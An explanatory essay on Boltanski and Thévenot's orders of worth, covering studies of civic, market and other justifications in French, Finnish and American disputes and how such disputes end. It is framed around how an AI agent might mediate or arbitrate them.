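# How an AI agent should arbitrate disputes that invoke incompatible kinds of justification

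## What kinds of justification do people appeal to in a dispute?

Orders of worth are general standards of what makes people and things count for more or less. People draw on them when they have to justify a claim. One person may say that a decision is unfair because it treats some families worse than others, while another says it is fair because it saves money. The idea comes from the French sociologist Luc Boltanski and economist Laurent Thévenot, whose book *De la justification* (1991; English translation *On Justification*, 2006) described six orders. Later work added two more. There is no common measure for ranking equality against price, or either of them against loyalty, so two people can each have a good argument without answering the other's. An AI agent that has to settle such a dispute, or help the parties settle it, faces the same difficulty.

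### Who eats first

Boltanski and Thévenot (1999), in *The Sociology of Critical Capacity*, a short statement of the theory, take the case of a meal. The table is too large for the guests to help themselves, so the host has to serve somebody first, and everybody can see who it is. Should it be the grandmother or the host's boss? Guests may read the order of service as a ranking of their importance, and here more than one ranking is available. If the guests tacitly agree on which qualities matter this evening, the meal runs smoothly and the ranking looks natural. If they don't, somebody may protest. (The host can also dodge the question by sending the dishes round the table, so that the seating decides and coming first means nothing.)

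On this account, a dispute begins when people who do things together realise that they cannot go on as before, and one of them says so. They may be quarrelling over dirty plates, a house that several heirs want or a computer whose data somebody has erased. Both the critic and the person criticised must then give reasons, and both are bound by the same rules about which reasons are acceptable. These rules exclude, for example, disliking the other person's face.

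The article's practical rule is that a criticism or justification is legitimate when the speaker could stand by it in front of any newcomer, whatever the newcomer's social characteristics. A host who served the boss first in the hope of a promotion could hardly say so to whoever came through the door. But the host could say that the boss carries the heaviest responsibilities of anyone present, and even a newcomer who disagreed would recognise that as something one can argue about. The rule therefore pushes speakers away from private motives and towards general ones. *Forms of valuing nature* (Thévenot, Moody and Lafaye, 2000), which compares environmental disputes in France and the United States, treats this as a practical requirement of speaking in public. Anyone who makes a public claim has to refer to some general interest or common good, offer proof, and expect opponents to criticise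 the claim on equally legitimate grounds.

General reasons also need what Boltanski and Thévenot call a principle of equivalence, which states the respect in which different people or things can be compared. In their example, two drivers collide. The first driver's wife is ill, his son has bad grades and his boss has humiliated him that day. The second driver's mother died the day before, and a publisher has turned down his book. Each feels that the crash is the last straw, but none of these troubles helps to decide who was at fault. To avoid coming to blows, the drivers have to set most of their grievances aside as private and converge on what makes this crash comparable with others, such as the highway code and the state of the tyres.

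Equivalence also makes it possible to count. Take the author who tells a colleague that he always does the photocopying and the chores while she sits in an armchair reading exciting books. He has gathered up scattered events from months of work, put them under one heading and set the total against hers. Without some agreed sense in which an hour at the copier compares with an hour of reading, the complaint has no content. (People also have ways of living together in which they deliberately avoid such sums, love among them.)

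### Six orders, and two later ones

Boltanski and Thévenot argue that people draw on a limited number of principles of equivalence in most ordinary disputes, each tied to its own idea of the common good. Strangers can argue because the same principles apply across many disputes, and the dinner poses a problem because there is more than one principle. The table gives their original six.

| Order of worth | Measure of worth | Accepted evidence | Typical relation | Source text |
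|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civic | Collective interest | Formal and official documents | Solidarity | Rousseau, *The Social Contract* |
| Market | Price | Sums of money | Exchange | Adam Smith, *The Wealth of Nations* |
| Industrial | Productivity, efficiency | Measurable criteria, statistics | Functional link | The works of Saint-Simon |
| Domestic | Esteem, reputation | Oral accounts, examples, anecdotes | Trust | Bossuet, *Politics Drawn from the Very Words of Holy Scripture* |
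| Inspired | Grace, nonconformity, creativity | Emotion | Passion | Augustine, *The City of God* |
| Fame | Renown | Signs of public esteem | Recognition | Hobbes, *Leviathan* (the chapter on honour) |

The column on evidence matters because two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about which facts are evidence. A story about how a foreman looked after his apprentices is good proof in the domestic order, but it proves almost nothing in the industrial order, where the relevant evidence is output figures.

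Some neighbouring orders are easy to confuse. People use both market and industrial arguments when they discuss the economy, but Boltanski and Thévenot insist on separating them. The market order values rich buyers and sellers who seize opportunities, unhampered by personal ties. The industrial order values experts whose methods are reliable and who plan years ahead. A well-run factory that makes goods nobody wants to buy therefore ranks high in the industrial order and low in the market order. The domestic order and the order of fame are also easy to confuse, because both value reputation. Domestic reputation depends on a person's place in a chain of personal ties, as with an elder whom a family trusts. Fame depends only on how many people recognise a person, whether or not they have met.

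In the inspired order, unlike the others, worth does not depend on other people's opinions. Artists may accept prizes and money, but in this order they never treat success as what makes the work good. In the civic order, individuals have little worth while they pursue their own interests. They gain worth as members or representatives of a group, and the objects that matter are rules, procedures and ballot boxes.

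In the dinner example, the grandmother's claim belongs to the table's domestic order. The boss's claim could be industrial, if the guests are thinking of professional competence. But bosses also rank high in the domestic order, which extends the model of the family to the firm, so the two guests might be competing on the same scale. An observer therefore can't identify the order from a label such as "boss" alone.

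Boltanski and the management scholar Eve Chiapello added the project order later. *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (Boltanski and Chiapello, 2006) summarises a study of two sets of French-language management writing, one from 1959 to 1969 and one from 1989 to 1994, each of about 50 texts. The original six orders could not account for everything the later writers praised. Those writers admired people who were always active, moved easily from one project to the next, made contacts and passed them on to their teammates. They looked down on rigidity, attachment to one's roots and the inability to trust others. Worth in this order means being active and connected, whether or not one is paid for it, and the characteristic test is whether a person can move from one project to another.

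Boltanski and Chiapello also counted the vocabulary of each order in both sets. Words of the project order rose from 1,114 occurrences to 3,996, moving it from fifth place to second, while the industrial order stayed first but fell from 6,764 to 4,972. The texts are advice to managers, mostly by consultants, so the counts are decent evidence that a new way of praising people had appeared in that literature, but much weaker evidence about what employees said when they quarrelled.

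The status of the green order, in which protecting nature confers worth, is less settled. Cloutier, Gond and Leca (2017), in *Justification, Evaluation and Critique in the Study of Organizations*, report that Claudette Lafaye and Thévenot raised the possibility of such an order in 1993 and left it open. Environmental arguments might fit into the existing orders, for instance as arguments about efficiency or collective interest, or they might need an order of their own. They might also call for a deeper change in the theory, because the orders compare human beings, and a river cannot argue for itself. Many later researchers have treated green as an order anyway.

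### One day-care centre, eight arguments

The Finnish sociologists Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio (2016) illustrate the orders with an invented case in *Justifications analysis*. A city announces that it will close a day-care centre, and the parents want to save it. What can they say in public?

The parents can make a civic argument that every child has a right to proper day care, and that closure would leave the children of this neighbourhood worse off than others in the city. A market argument would be that small units cost less than large ones. An industrial argument would be that experts planned the network using studies that found small units help children's language development. On domestic grounds, the parents could say that the centre has been the heart of the neighbourhood for decades and that the whole community respects the woman who runs it. An inspired argument would be that its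 devoted staff put the arts first and the children's creativity flourishes. The parents could appeal to fame by mentioning that a famous, award-winning paediatrician founded the centre. They could also make a green argument that parents will have to drive further, which means more pollution and faster climate change.

Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio give seven arguments and leave out the project order. An eighth, based on that order, might be that newly arrived parents meet people, hear about work and start things together at the centre, and that closing it would cut those connections.

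All eight arguments support the same demand ("keep it open"), so the demand alone is little guide to what a party thinks is at stake. Classification therefore has to start from the claim, meaning one demand or criticism together with its reasons. A single claim may also draw on several orders. The argument about rights needs support from a statute or a comparison between districts, while the argument about language development needs a study. A hurried listener might still group the two together because both concern the good of the children.

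Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio treat the market argument as a moral position like the others, although people often consider it neutral. Choosing a policy because it saves money assumes that money is a proper measure of worth for that decision. A city official who says that closure is cheaper may believe that the city is presenting facts while the parents are bringing in values. But the official still has to give the parents a reason for using that measure, even if it is the right one.

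### What every order has in common

The orders differ in content, but Boltanski and Thévenot find the same structure in each, and they think this explains how people can move from one to another. Two constraints define the structure. The first, which they call common humanity, is that all persons are equal as members of humankind. The second is that each order ranks people by worth, according to its own principle.

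These constraints are in tension, because the first treats people as equals and the other ranks them. The model resolves this by separating people from the states they are in. No one's rank is permanent, since an expert can fall behind, a novice can catch up, and a famous singer can sink into obscurity. A theory that fixed people's worth permanently would break the first constraint, and Boltanski and Thévenot cite the eugenic order that Alexis Carrel tried to construct. The model therefore excludes some rankings, including some that have had many adherents.

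Boltanski and Chiapello's later summary adds two conditions that make a ranking easier for those at the bottom to accept. First, high worth has to benefit people of low worth. In the domestic order, the father gives protection in return for respect, and in the project order, a good leader makes teammates more employable. Second, high worth has to require sacrifices, such as giving up lifelong plans and anything else that would limit one's availability in the project order.

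### Tests, and two ways to attack them

Because nobody's worth is permanent, people can always question it. Someone might object that the best computer in the office has gone to a programmer who is not the best, or that the eldest son, who will inherit the estate, lacks the moral qualities to manage it. Talk alone rarely settles such doubts. The parties need a test, which uses the facts and objects relevant in a given order to settle who or what has more worth in that order. A test for the programmer might use programs and credentials, but not a football match or a family tree, which are irrelevant to who should get the computer.

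Boltanski and Thévenot give objects a larger role in disputes than theories of argument usually do. *Remarks on the Nature of Justification* (Susen, 2017) quotes their book as saying that a test involves people "in a world of things that serve as evidence", and that without those things they lack the means to resolve the dispute. An arbiter who knows only what the parties said, and has not seen evidence such as the accounts, the building or the minutes of the meeting, lacks much of what a test requires.

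A fair test also has to specify what it measures and exclude everything else. Boltanski and Chiapello contrast it with a test of strength, in which any advantage that works is allowed. Paying a literary critic for a good review shows a kind of strength, but not whether the novel is inspired. In practice, fairness is a matter of degree. Organisers of elections, examinations and sporting contests keep tightening the rules to exclude irrelevant advantages, and they never finish, because there is no limit to the relationships that might affect a judgement.

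A party who dislikes the result of a test can argue that somebody carried it out badly (internal criticism) or that it was the wrong test because another order should apply (external criticism). The 1999 article illustrates the contrast with two school examinations.

In the first case, the examination is supposed to measure a pupil's abilities, which makes it mainly an industrial test. A critic alleges that the teacher, perhaps without realising it, took into account the pupil's elegant jacket and distinguished accent, which are signs of family wealth. The critic accepts examinations in general, so the remedy is to hold a new, purer one in which the teacher cannot detect signs of wealth.

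The second examination takes place while students are demonstrating outside for civil rights. A teacher objects that his colleagues are carrying on with it while the police beat students in the street. He says that solidarity with the students is what matters now. No improvement to the examination would satisfy him, because he wants a civic standard to replace the industrial one for the day.

Boltanski and Thévenot count both cases as criticism from outside, because the wealth that spoiled the first examination belongs to another order. They reserve "internal" for faults that one can describe without leaving the order. But the first critic accepts the principle of the test and asks only for a better test, so for settling the dispute, the complaint belongs with internal criticism. Boltanski and Chiapello make the same distinction between corrective criticism, which improves a test, and radical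 criticism, which seeks to eliminate or replace it.

The day-care dispute can also take either form. If the parents and the city agree that money should decide, they may argue for months about whether closure saves any, but a good set of accounts could end the dispute. If the parents reply that profitability is beside the point and that the city must treat children in different neighbourhoods equally, the accounts can't settle the dispute, because the parties now have two tests to choose between. They can return to a single test, or they can reach a compromise, which keeps elements of both orders without settling which principle ranks higher.

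External criticism is easier in some places than in others. In a room that contains only desks, examination papers and a clock, a critic has little on which to base an objection, but if there are also shouting and police, a civic objection is fairly easy to make. Boltanski and Thévenot suggest that this is why organisers remove objects that belong to other orders from important tests. They also crossed the six orders with one another to chart which criticisms people make most often. They report that in France it is extremely common to expose hidden domestic ties from a civic standpoint, for example by revealing that a mayor is a relative or friend of the developer who won the contract for a new playground. Conversely, someone who values warm personal relations may complain that legal formality destroys them.

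### Why the same person argues in several orders

Boltanski and Thévenot tie the orders to situations. In a passage that Susen quotes, they write that principles of justice "are not attached to persons or groups but are instead embedded in situations", and that everyone has to be able to recognise those situations and adjust. Much of classical sociology tied values to social groups. On that view, trade unionists would appeal to the civic order, engineers to the industrial order and shopkeepers to the market order. Boltanski and Thévenot object that this makes agreement between members of different groups hard to explain, except as the result of domination, power or force.

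The article illustrates this with a day in the life of an aeronautical engineer. He designs a laboratory test for a prototype, then discusses with commercial managers which technical arguments will sell a new machine. At lunch he helps entertain a senator for public relations. Later he takes off his tie and goes to a union meeting. At home his wife criticizes him for being late, and in the evening he hears a newly discovered, inspired young pianist. The article does not label these situations, but they correspond fairly clearly, in turn, to the industrial, market, fame, civic, domestic and inspired orders.

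To get through such a day, the engineer has to set aside the principles he used in one situation when he moves to the next. The principles he relied on at the union meeting, for example, would not work well at home with his wife. Each principle counts as universal within its own situation, which is why the orders are formally incompatible. Cloutier and colleagues add that, under the theory, no order is superior in advance. Which one should prevail depends on the context, the people involved and the objects at hand.

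Anyone judging a dispute has to read the claim itself, because knowing that a party is a company, a parish or a trade union does not reveal which kind of justification it will invoke. A company may justify closing a plant on grounds of price and, a week later, justify keeping a long-standing supplier on grounds of loyalty.

### Where the list came from

Cloutier and colleagues trace the theory to the early 1980s, when Boltanski and Thévenot watched people from different occupations play games that involved classifying others by job and social background. When the players had to explain their classifications, they appealed to principles of justice as well as to logic.

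Boltanski and Thévenot developed their theory by moving back and forth between three bodies of material. The first was fieldwork on disputes, done with a group of graduate students, which supplied the arguments people actually use. In an example from their own profession, colleagues disagree about the worth of a new book. It sells well and is well known, but some object that it isn't systematic or isn't really creative. People in a quarrel seldom state the principle behind such remarks, so the second body of material was classic works of political philosophy, whose writers had to state their principles in order to convince anyone. Boltanski and Thévenot treated these works as grammars, which set out rules that people follow without having studied them.

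The third body of texts was a set of practical handbooks for life in modern companies, from which they drew the everyday objects that philosophers leave out. For the domestic order, a guide to manners for newly promoted staff provided objects such as visiting cards and gifts. They used two trade-union guides for the civic order and a creativity consultant's manual for the inspired order. They found no suitable French book for the market order, so they used a translation of the American *What They Don't Teach You at Harvard Business School*.

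The fieldwork gives this method good support because it ties the orders to real arguments. The handbooks offer less support than they seem to, because Boltanski and Thévenot picked them to match the philosophical texts. The fit between each handbook and its philosopher is therefore partly a result of the selection. The two also preferred philosophies of social equilibrium to those that stress power and force, so their list of orders covers what people can say in their own defence but leaves out some of what motivates them.

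They wrote only that they supposed six orders to be enough for most ordinary situations, and that the number was not magical. The orders are historical constructions. Some weaken and others emerge, and in 1999 they asked whether a green order or a "communicative" one was forming. Cloutier and colleagues confirm that the original list was never meant to be exhaustive. Anyone who uses it to sort claims should therefore expect some to fit badly, and should have a separate category for them.

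### Mediators and arbitrators

Parties who cannot settle a dispute themselves may bring in a third person as a mediator or an arbitrator. A mediator helps them reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. An arbitrator hears both sides and issues a binding decision. In everyday English, "arbitrate" can mean either, but the orders of worth require different things of each role.

A mediator in the day-care case would need to notice that the parents are appealing to equal treatment and the city to its budget, and help each side understand the basis of the other's argument. The mediator need not decide which of the two should prevail. If the parties find a way to keep the centre open at lower cost, they can sign the agreement for different reasons. An arbitrator has less freedom, because if the parties disagree about which test applies, the arbitrator has to apply one of their tests, combine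 several or bring in another to reach a binding decision. The losing side can then challenge the arbitrator's right to make that choice.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in arbitration than in mediation. If a mediator restates the parents' complaint about equality as a complaint about cost, they can correct the mediator, and can walk out if nothing changes. If an arbitrator makes the same mistake, it becomes part of the decision, and the parents are bound by it unless they can appeal.

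## What do studies of real disputes show?

According to the theory, anyone can argue in any of the orders, and which one fits depends on the situation. Sociologists have compared this claim with what people wrote to a newspaper, told interviewers and said to city officials, mostly in France, Finland and the United States. The disputes below involved only people, so they give an arbiter some idea of what parties will say but don't show how well an AI system would handle it.

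### Which complaints get a hearing

The earliest of these studies came before the list of six orders. According to Boltanski (2008), in *Kritiske handlinger, krav om retfærdiggørelse og bearbejdning af sociale modsætninger*, it began with interviews with French managers. Some employers had sidelined middle managers, many of them self-taught, and made their work impossible so that they would resign without compensation. These managers had become completely absorbed in their cases. They compiled files of proof, tried to identify hidden enemies and analysed their colleagues' smallest gestures.

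Boltanski then looked for the same thing in ordinary life. With Yann Darré and Marie-Ange Schiltz, he studied letters denouncing an injustice that *Le Monde* had received over three years, and published the results in 1984. His later account does not give the number of letters. Some writers had enclosed files of up to 40 pages. The newspaper's journalists thought that many of the letters came from mentally disturbed people. To measure this impression, the researchers asked a panel to read the letters and rate how normal or mad each writer seemed, from 1 to 10. They also coded the letters on more than 100 variables, then analyzed the ratings and variables together using correspondence analysis, a statistical technique that maps which features tend to occur together.

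The aim was to find out what a public complaint must look like for readers to consider it at all, even if they then decide it is unfounded. A good complaint presents the wrong as affecting a larger group, perhaps everybody. It also keeps some distance between the roles of victim, persecutor, denouncer and judge. Readers tended to find a letter abnormal when the victim was also the denouncer and the accused was a relative or close acquaintance. The impression was stronger when the writer clumsily tried to make a private quarrel sound general, or to hide how close the people involved were. Boltanski concludes that the writers who seemed mad had the same sense of what is normal as everyone else, but were less skilled at applying the rules in public.

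The marks record how readers reacted. They don't show which writers were ill, let alone which were right. A manager whose firm really had forced him out would be both victim and denouncer, so these criteria would put him at a disadvantage from the start. An arbiter could easily react as the panel did and discount a sound claim because its author tells it badly. The study is weaker support for the list of orders, because it contrasted only two poles, close personal relations and public space. Those poles later became the domestic and civic orders, and the rest came from the search for other ways of making a complaint general.

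Boltanski returned to *Le Monde* with Arnaud Esquerre for a book published in 2022, to study nearly 120,000 reader comments posted on its website in autumn 2019. *Actualiser la logique des discours sur l'actualité* (Neveu, 2022), a review of the book, reports that the two also obtained the comments that moderators had rejected, which made up 17% of the total. Moderators rejected pseudonymous comments twice as often as others. Commenters claimed to speak for a "we" less often than the writers of the earlier letters. Many adopted an ironic or bitter tone and relied only on their own experience.

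Some of the change may be due to the medium, since comments on the news are not requests for redress. Neveu also complains that the book reports rather few indicators for so much material. Still, the comments are a reason for caution about the 1984 criteria. An arbiter that expected a serious complainant to speak for a group would be relying on a convention that may have weakened among readers of the same newspaper where Boltanski found it.

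### A tunnel in the Pyrenees and a dam in California

The comparison of environmental disputes in France and the United States was a harder test of the list of orders, because researchers had done their earlier empirical work with it in France. Thévenot (2001), in *Constituer l'environnement en chose publique*, describes the two cases. Thévenot worked with Jean-François Germe, Marie-Noëlle Godet and Claudette Lafaye on the dispute over the Somport tunnel and its access road through the Aspe valley in the Pyrenees. He and Michael Moody studied the dispute over a proposed dam on the Clavey, one of the last undammed rivers in the Californian Sierra. Both studies were part of a larger project in which eleven French and American researchers compared how people in the two countries judge matters such as racism, sexual harassment and scandalous works of art.

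Most of the orders also appeared regularly in the United States, but market arguments were much more prominent there and domestic ones weaker. Americans also combined market and civic arguments with little difficulty, while in France that combination had drawn heavy criticism, at least until shortly before Thévenot wrote.

The campaign against the dam shows that people can argue in an order of justification far from what they care about. The opponents divided the arguments among associations, each specialising in a particular order. One association made only market arguments, on behalf of the electricity companies' customers. It argued that power from the dam would cost more than the cheapest power on a deregulated market, which would come from gas-fired plants because they need the least investment. By the environmentalists' own account, this argument for gas-fired power did the most to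 stop the dam.

An arbiter who knew only that association's submission would have thought the dispute was about electricity prices. A ruling based on cheap power alone would also have been easy to challenge. Thévenot notes that California's deregulated market ran into such trouble that the state had to declare an emergency in January 2001, which would have given the dam's supporters reason to come back with new figures.

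The other difference concerned private interests. Local opponents of the dam formed a coalition, which elected politicians saw as legitimate because it brought together a variety of individual interests. The researchers found nothing like it in the French case. Thévenot's explanation is that in France an individual interest carries little weight against the common good, whereas Americans can treat it as a respectable contribution to a public decision if people state it in a form others can negotiate over. If that is right, an arbiter with French expectations might hear "this would hurt my business" as an admission of selfishness when the speaker meant it as a proper argument.

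Some of what mattered to the opponents hardly took the form of an argument. Phyllis, a Me-wuk woman who still gathered wild plants in the area, first showed the researchers an album of photographs that forestry staff had taken of her plants, then told them they could not understand the threat unless they visited the place with her. They found no plants that day, which disappointed the researchers but did not seem to trouble her. Unlike the walk, the album resembled a botanical inventory, which any stranger could assess.

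In the Pyrenees, Eric Doidy studied anglers who similarly turned what they knew from years of fishing into evidence officials could use. They photographed the same river banks day after day. The photographs showed that the retaining wall of the widened road kept the river from overflowing and sped up the current, which carried away the gravel where fish spawn. The anglers could then include what they knew in a memorandum to the authorities, including the French environment ministry and the European Commission. A party without a camera, or without allies who know what an official will read, may be unable to turn the same knowledge into usable evidence.

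Two disputes are a small basis for comparing two countries. In the volume edited by Lamont and Thévenot, the researchers say they used fixed categories, and looked at actions as well as arguments, to avoid reinforcing stereotypes of the two cultures. Their conclusion about market arguments has some support from Michèle Lamont's work on racism, which Thévenot cites. In that work, Americans often defended equality by saying that money makes people equal, and that Black and white people alike want a decent wage and a decent car.

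### Most claims mix several orders

Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio (2016) provide the counts that the Franco-American comparison lacks. Their larger dataset covers the debate about globalisation in a Finnish newspaper between 1999 and 2005. They picked nine events at which use of the word "globalisation" peaked, and searched the archive from one week before each event to three weeks after it. They found 491 articles containing 717 claims, and coded which orders each claim used.

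| Order of worth | Share of claims using it | Share of all justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Civic | 82% | 48% |
| Market | 55% | 32% |
| Industrial | 18% | 11% |
| Green | 10% | 6% |
| Fame | 3% | 2% |
| Domestic | 2% | 1% |

The first column of figures comes from the article and adds up to 170%, because one claim can use several orders. The second column is each share divided by that total. The article prints 1,217 beneath the shares, which is probably the number of justifications, although it looks like the number of claims. The article's note on sampling gives 717 claims, and 1.7 times 717 is about 1,219.

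On average, then, a claim drew on 1.7 orders. The civic and market shares add up to 137%, so individual speakers must have used both orders in at least 37% of the claims, even though these are the two that people most often set against each other. Some of these speakers mentioned the market only to attack it. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio recorded whether a claim appealed to an order or criticised it, but the published shares do not separate the two. For instance, when protesters in Seattle said that free trade increases inequality, they coded the claim as appealing to the civic order and criticising the market order. The 55% market share therefore measures how often the market came up, and probably overstates how often anyone relied on it.

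Other claims combined orders by presenting one good as the consequence of another. An opinion piece on China's entry to the World Trade Organization argued that economic liberalisation always leads to demands for other rights, so anyone who wants democracy should support trade. In 2005 the World Bank argued in the opposite direction, saying that equal opportunities raise productivity and growth. Some speakers put reasons side by side. A Helsinki tenants' association opposed a change in the rules for blocks of flats because it would weaken residents' democracy, make maintenance less efficient and cost the city the savings that residents' involvement brings.

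How the reasons in an argument are connected affects how much of it survives when one of them is refuted. The argument about China fails if somebody shows that liberalisation does not lead to democracy, because its civic part depends on that prediction. The tenants would lose only one of their three reasons if somebody showed that residents' democracy saves the city nothing. An arbiter would miss this difference by filing both claims under "civic and market", or by picking the most prominent order in each and ignoring the rest.

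Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio think mixing kinds of justification helps a claim succeed. The activists began by setting justice and democracy against economic growth. Later they argued that global markets need democratically agreed rules, which added market and industrial reasons to the civic one. Their favourite proposal was the Tobin tax, a levy on currency transactions whose proceeds would pay for development. It would use a cleverly designed instrument (industrial), under a democratic institution (civic), to make financial markets useful to humanity (market), and it carried the name of a Nobel laureate in economics (fame). In a 2001 poll, 70% of Finnish members of parliament favoured it. Even the Finnish representative of the International Chamber of Commerce wrote that trade should keep opening up under common international rules.

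This explanation is plausible, but the two researchers started from an argument that had done well and looked back at how its supporters had justified it. They did not compare it with narrower arguments or with broad ones that failed. An argument's popularity could also broaden its justifications, since each new ally (a trade union, a president, a business lobby) brings its own reasons.

### The expected order depends on the place and the subject

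The second set of data covers local disputes between citizens and city officials in the first half of 2005. Luhtakallio collected 198 articles from *Helsingin Sanomat* in Helsinki and *Le Progrès* in Lyon. The Finnish articles contained 140 claims and the French ones 127. She included only articles that reported an exchange between the two sides, and left out opinion pieces and editorials.

In Helsinki, almost half of the officials' justifications and a quarter of the citizens' were industrial. In Lyon, nearly half of the officials' justifications and more than a third of the citizens' were civic. Finnish parents who opposed the closure of a primary school said the city had used inaccurate population statistics, while French residents who opposed parking meters said the plan treated the city's districts unequally. Industrial arguments appeared in Lyon too, but hardly ever on their own. A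 Finnish environmental group, by contrast, could object to a planned gasworks solely because burning waste there would require particular filters.

People who appealed to the same order could still disagree. In the Lyon district of Gerland, residents told the city that elected representatives must follow the will of the people. The councillor replied that voters had given councillors a mandate to take the basic decisions, and that consultation could come afterwards. Both arguments are civic, and no statistics could have decided between them. The meaning of "civic" also varied between countries. Finns who argued in civic terms usually meant laws and agreements, while the French meant solidarity, equality and participation. A statute that would have been good civic evidence in Helsinki might therefore have been irrelevant in Lyon.

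Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio's own figures are a reason to be cautious about their portraits of "the civic French" and "the industrial Finns". In the globalisation debate, which was also Finnish, 11% of justifications were industrial and 48% were civic. The same newspaper carried both debates, so they differed mainly in the subject and the people arguing about it. The subjects also differed between the two cities. People in Helsinki were arguing about cuts to the city's network of schools, which invites talk of pupil numbers. In Lyon, the subjects included the schooling of undocumented immigrants' children and the frustrations of neighbourhood councils, and it is hard to discuss either without mentioning rights or democracy. These differences in topic probably explain some of the gap between the cities, but the article does not estimate how much.

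An arbiter should therefore expect local habits, but a rule such as "Finns argue from expertise" would have failed in the largest Finnish sample available. Earlier disputes of the same kind in the same place would be a safer guide.

Later researchers have used the method widely. *Oikeuttamisverkostot* (Lonkila, Luhtakallio and colleagues, 2021) lists studies of urban disputes in Russia, the quarrel over a Guggenheim museum in Helsinki and the public image of oil companies. It also develops a way to draw the orders as a network, illustrated with *New York Times* coverage of climate conferences. A network suits mixed claims better than a table of shares because its links show which orders people connect.

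There is much less evidence from outside Europe and North America. Boltanski mentions Mohamed Nachi's work on the sense of justice in a Tunisian village and Isabelle Thireau's on disputes in rural China as part of the same comparative programme. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio advise caution in applying the categories to non-Western cultures, because the categories have their roots in Western moral philosophy. In a dispute in Lagos or Jakarta, an arbiter should treat the six orders as a hypothesis about what people will say, and should be quicker to conclude that a claim fits none of them.

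### Do officials set the terms?

Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio also suggest that citizens often had to argue on terms that officials had chosen, even though in principle all orders are equally good and everyone can use any of them. This is their most troubling argument for an arbiter.

Their best example is the library in Viherlaakso, a district in the Helsinki region. Residents said that the city should keep it because it cost little to run and closing it would save little. The researchers find this startling, because a civic defence of a public library is easy to think of. They add that Finnish citizens almost always combined arguments from rights, law or democracy with industrial or market reasons, and did so more often than officials. In Lyon, the pressure was towards civic arguments. Officials justified their positions by the principles of participatory democracy, and opponents answered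 with another civic argument, though they could have said that the participation procedures did not work.

The shares partly fit this account. In both cities, officials used the dominant order more than citizens did, as one would expect if the order was theirs. But three quarters of the citizens' justifications in Helsinki were not industrial, so if officials were imposing an order, it did not shape most of what citizens said.

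The library example can also be read in a more ordinary way. If a city says that it must close a library to save money, the obvious reply is that closing it won't save much. This is internal criticism, and it is often the easiest way to win, because the residents need only correct a figure and don't have to persuade the council to adopt a different test. The environmentalists in California used a market argument in the same way, and they founded an association for the purpose. We can't tell from the text alone whether such a choice was shrewd or forced. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio partly concede this when they describe the shared order as one that both sides found suitable, or strategically reasonable, "if not unavoidable".

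In the dispute over globalisation, by contrast, activists had far less formal power than the World Trade Organization or the business lobby, but they still got a newspaper debate about trade to revolve around justice and democracy. They also had to make concessions, adding market and industrial reasons to win allies. But a business representative ended up using the activists' phrase, writing about common rules of the game.

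To settle the matter, one would need to know what the residents of Viherlaakso said to each other before they spoke to the city, or whether groups that kept to civic arguments lost more often. The article reports neither. The claim that weaker parties adopt the officials' order is therefore a reasonable suspicion with some support, and well short of an established result. (Whether the theory as a whole neglects power is a larger question, which comes up again below.)

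The findings are also uncertain because they rely on newspaper reports. A resident may speak for ten minutes at a meeting about childhood memories, fairness and the heating bill, and the reporter may keep only the sentence that answers the official. Luhtakallio selected only articles that reported an exchange, so her sample favours such sentences. Much of the material is also in reported speech, so the mixture of orders in a claim may partly come from the journalist who condensed it. This selection and condensing could make citizens look more compliant than they were. It could also hide domestic arguments, which rely on anecdote and personal ties and are easy to cut.

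An arbiter has an advantage over the researchers here because the parties can answer its questions. If the residents argue only about the cost of the library, the arbiter can ask whether they would accept the closure if the city's figures turned out to be correct. If they would, the accounts can settle the dispute. If not, they have another reason, and the arbiter should hear it before deciding anything about the accounts.

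## How do disputes across kinds of justification end, and which compromises last?

Good financial accounts can settle the dispute over the Viherlaakso library only if the residents and the city both accept cost as the test. Parties who don't share a test may still agree on one, reach a compromise, or drop the matter without agreeing.

### One test, both tests or none

Boltanski and Thévenot write that a dispute can end when both sides return to a single test. In the day-care case, the parents might stop arguing about equal treatment and challenge the city's decision using its own accounts. Or the city might concede that equal treatment comes first and compare how it treats the districts. Either way, the test gives a result that both sides have reason to accept. But the side that gave up its own test loses part of its case before anyone looks at the evidence, and it may bring the abandoned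 argument back later.

In a compromise, neither side has to give up its test. Suppose that the city keeps the centre open and the parents accept that it will also take children from a neighbouring district, which lowers the cost per child. The city can defend the result as economical and the parents can defend it as fair. Nobody has had to say how much equality a given saving is worth. Oldenhof, Postma and Putters (2014), in *On Justification Work*, a study of public managers, contrast compromise with the responses that writers on public administration usually describe, such as trading one value off against another or keeping the two apart. A compromise deals with both values at once. (Some offers that cross from one order to another offend the people who receive them, a problem that comes up below.)

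A dispute can also end in a private deal. If the city quietly promises the loudest parent a place in a better centre, the protest may stop, but neither the city nor that parent could defend the deal to the other parents. Boltanski and Thévenot set aside such agreements, which merely suit two individuals in particular circumstances.

People often drop a dispute with no test and no new agreement. Boltanski and Thévenot find these endings puzzling. They think that explaining them probably requires looking beyond justice, which depends on comparing people and things, to relationships in which people put comparison aside, as in forgiveness. They also argue that it often takes effort and skill not to see what is going wrong, or at least not to bring it up, and that ordinary relationships would be impossible without that skill. They reject the view that such silence is merely a result of domination.

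Such a peace can break down. Someone who has done the photocopying for twenty years without keeping count may suddenly start counting, and feel like a fool for not having noticed. People who go through this often call it a moment of truth, but Boltanski and Thévenot think the state in which people calculate is no more real than the state in which they hold back from calculating. If they are right, a complete record of old grievances can do harm as well as good. An AI agent that kept one and produced it whenever the parties met would make it harder for them to forgive each other.

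### Why compromises are easy to attack

Compromises are easy to denounce because the parties act as if a higher principle made the two orders comparable, but none of them can state that principle. Boltanski and Thévenot give the example of workers' rights, which combine the civic order, where citizens have rights, with the industrial order, where workers have worth because they are productive. The compromise ties some of a citizen's rights to participation in production.

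Boltanski and Thévenot say that "workers' rights" combines civic and industrial justifications in a way that would not survive a test of consistency, although the phrase is so familiar that it sounds like a single idea. A civic critic could ask why people should lose protection when they lose their jobs, and an industrial critic could ask why a careless worker should have as much protection as a good one. Answering both would require a rule for how much weight to give citizenship and output, and defenders of workers' rights have never had to agree on one.

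So even an innocent question like "what principle have you agreed on?" could break up a working settlement. A mediator can usually avoid asking it. An arbitrator who has to give reasons for a decision may not be able to, and the losing party will see from those reasons where to challenge the decision.

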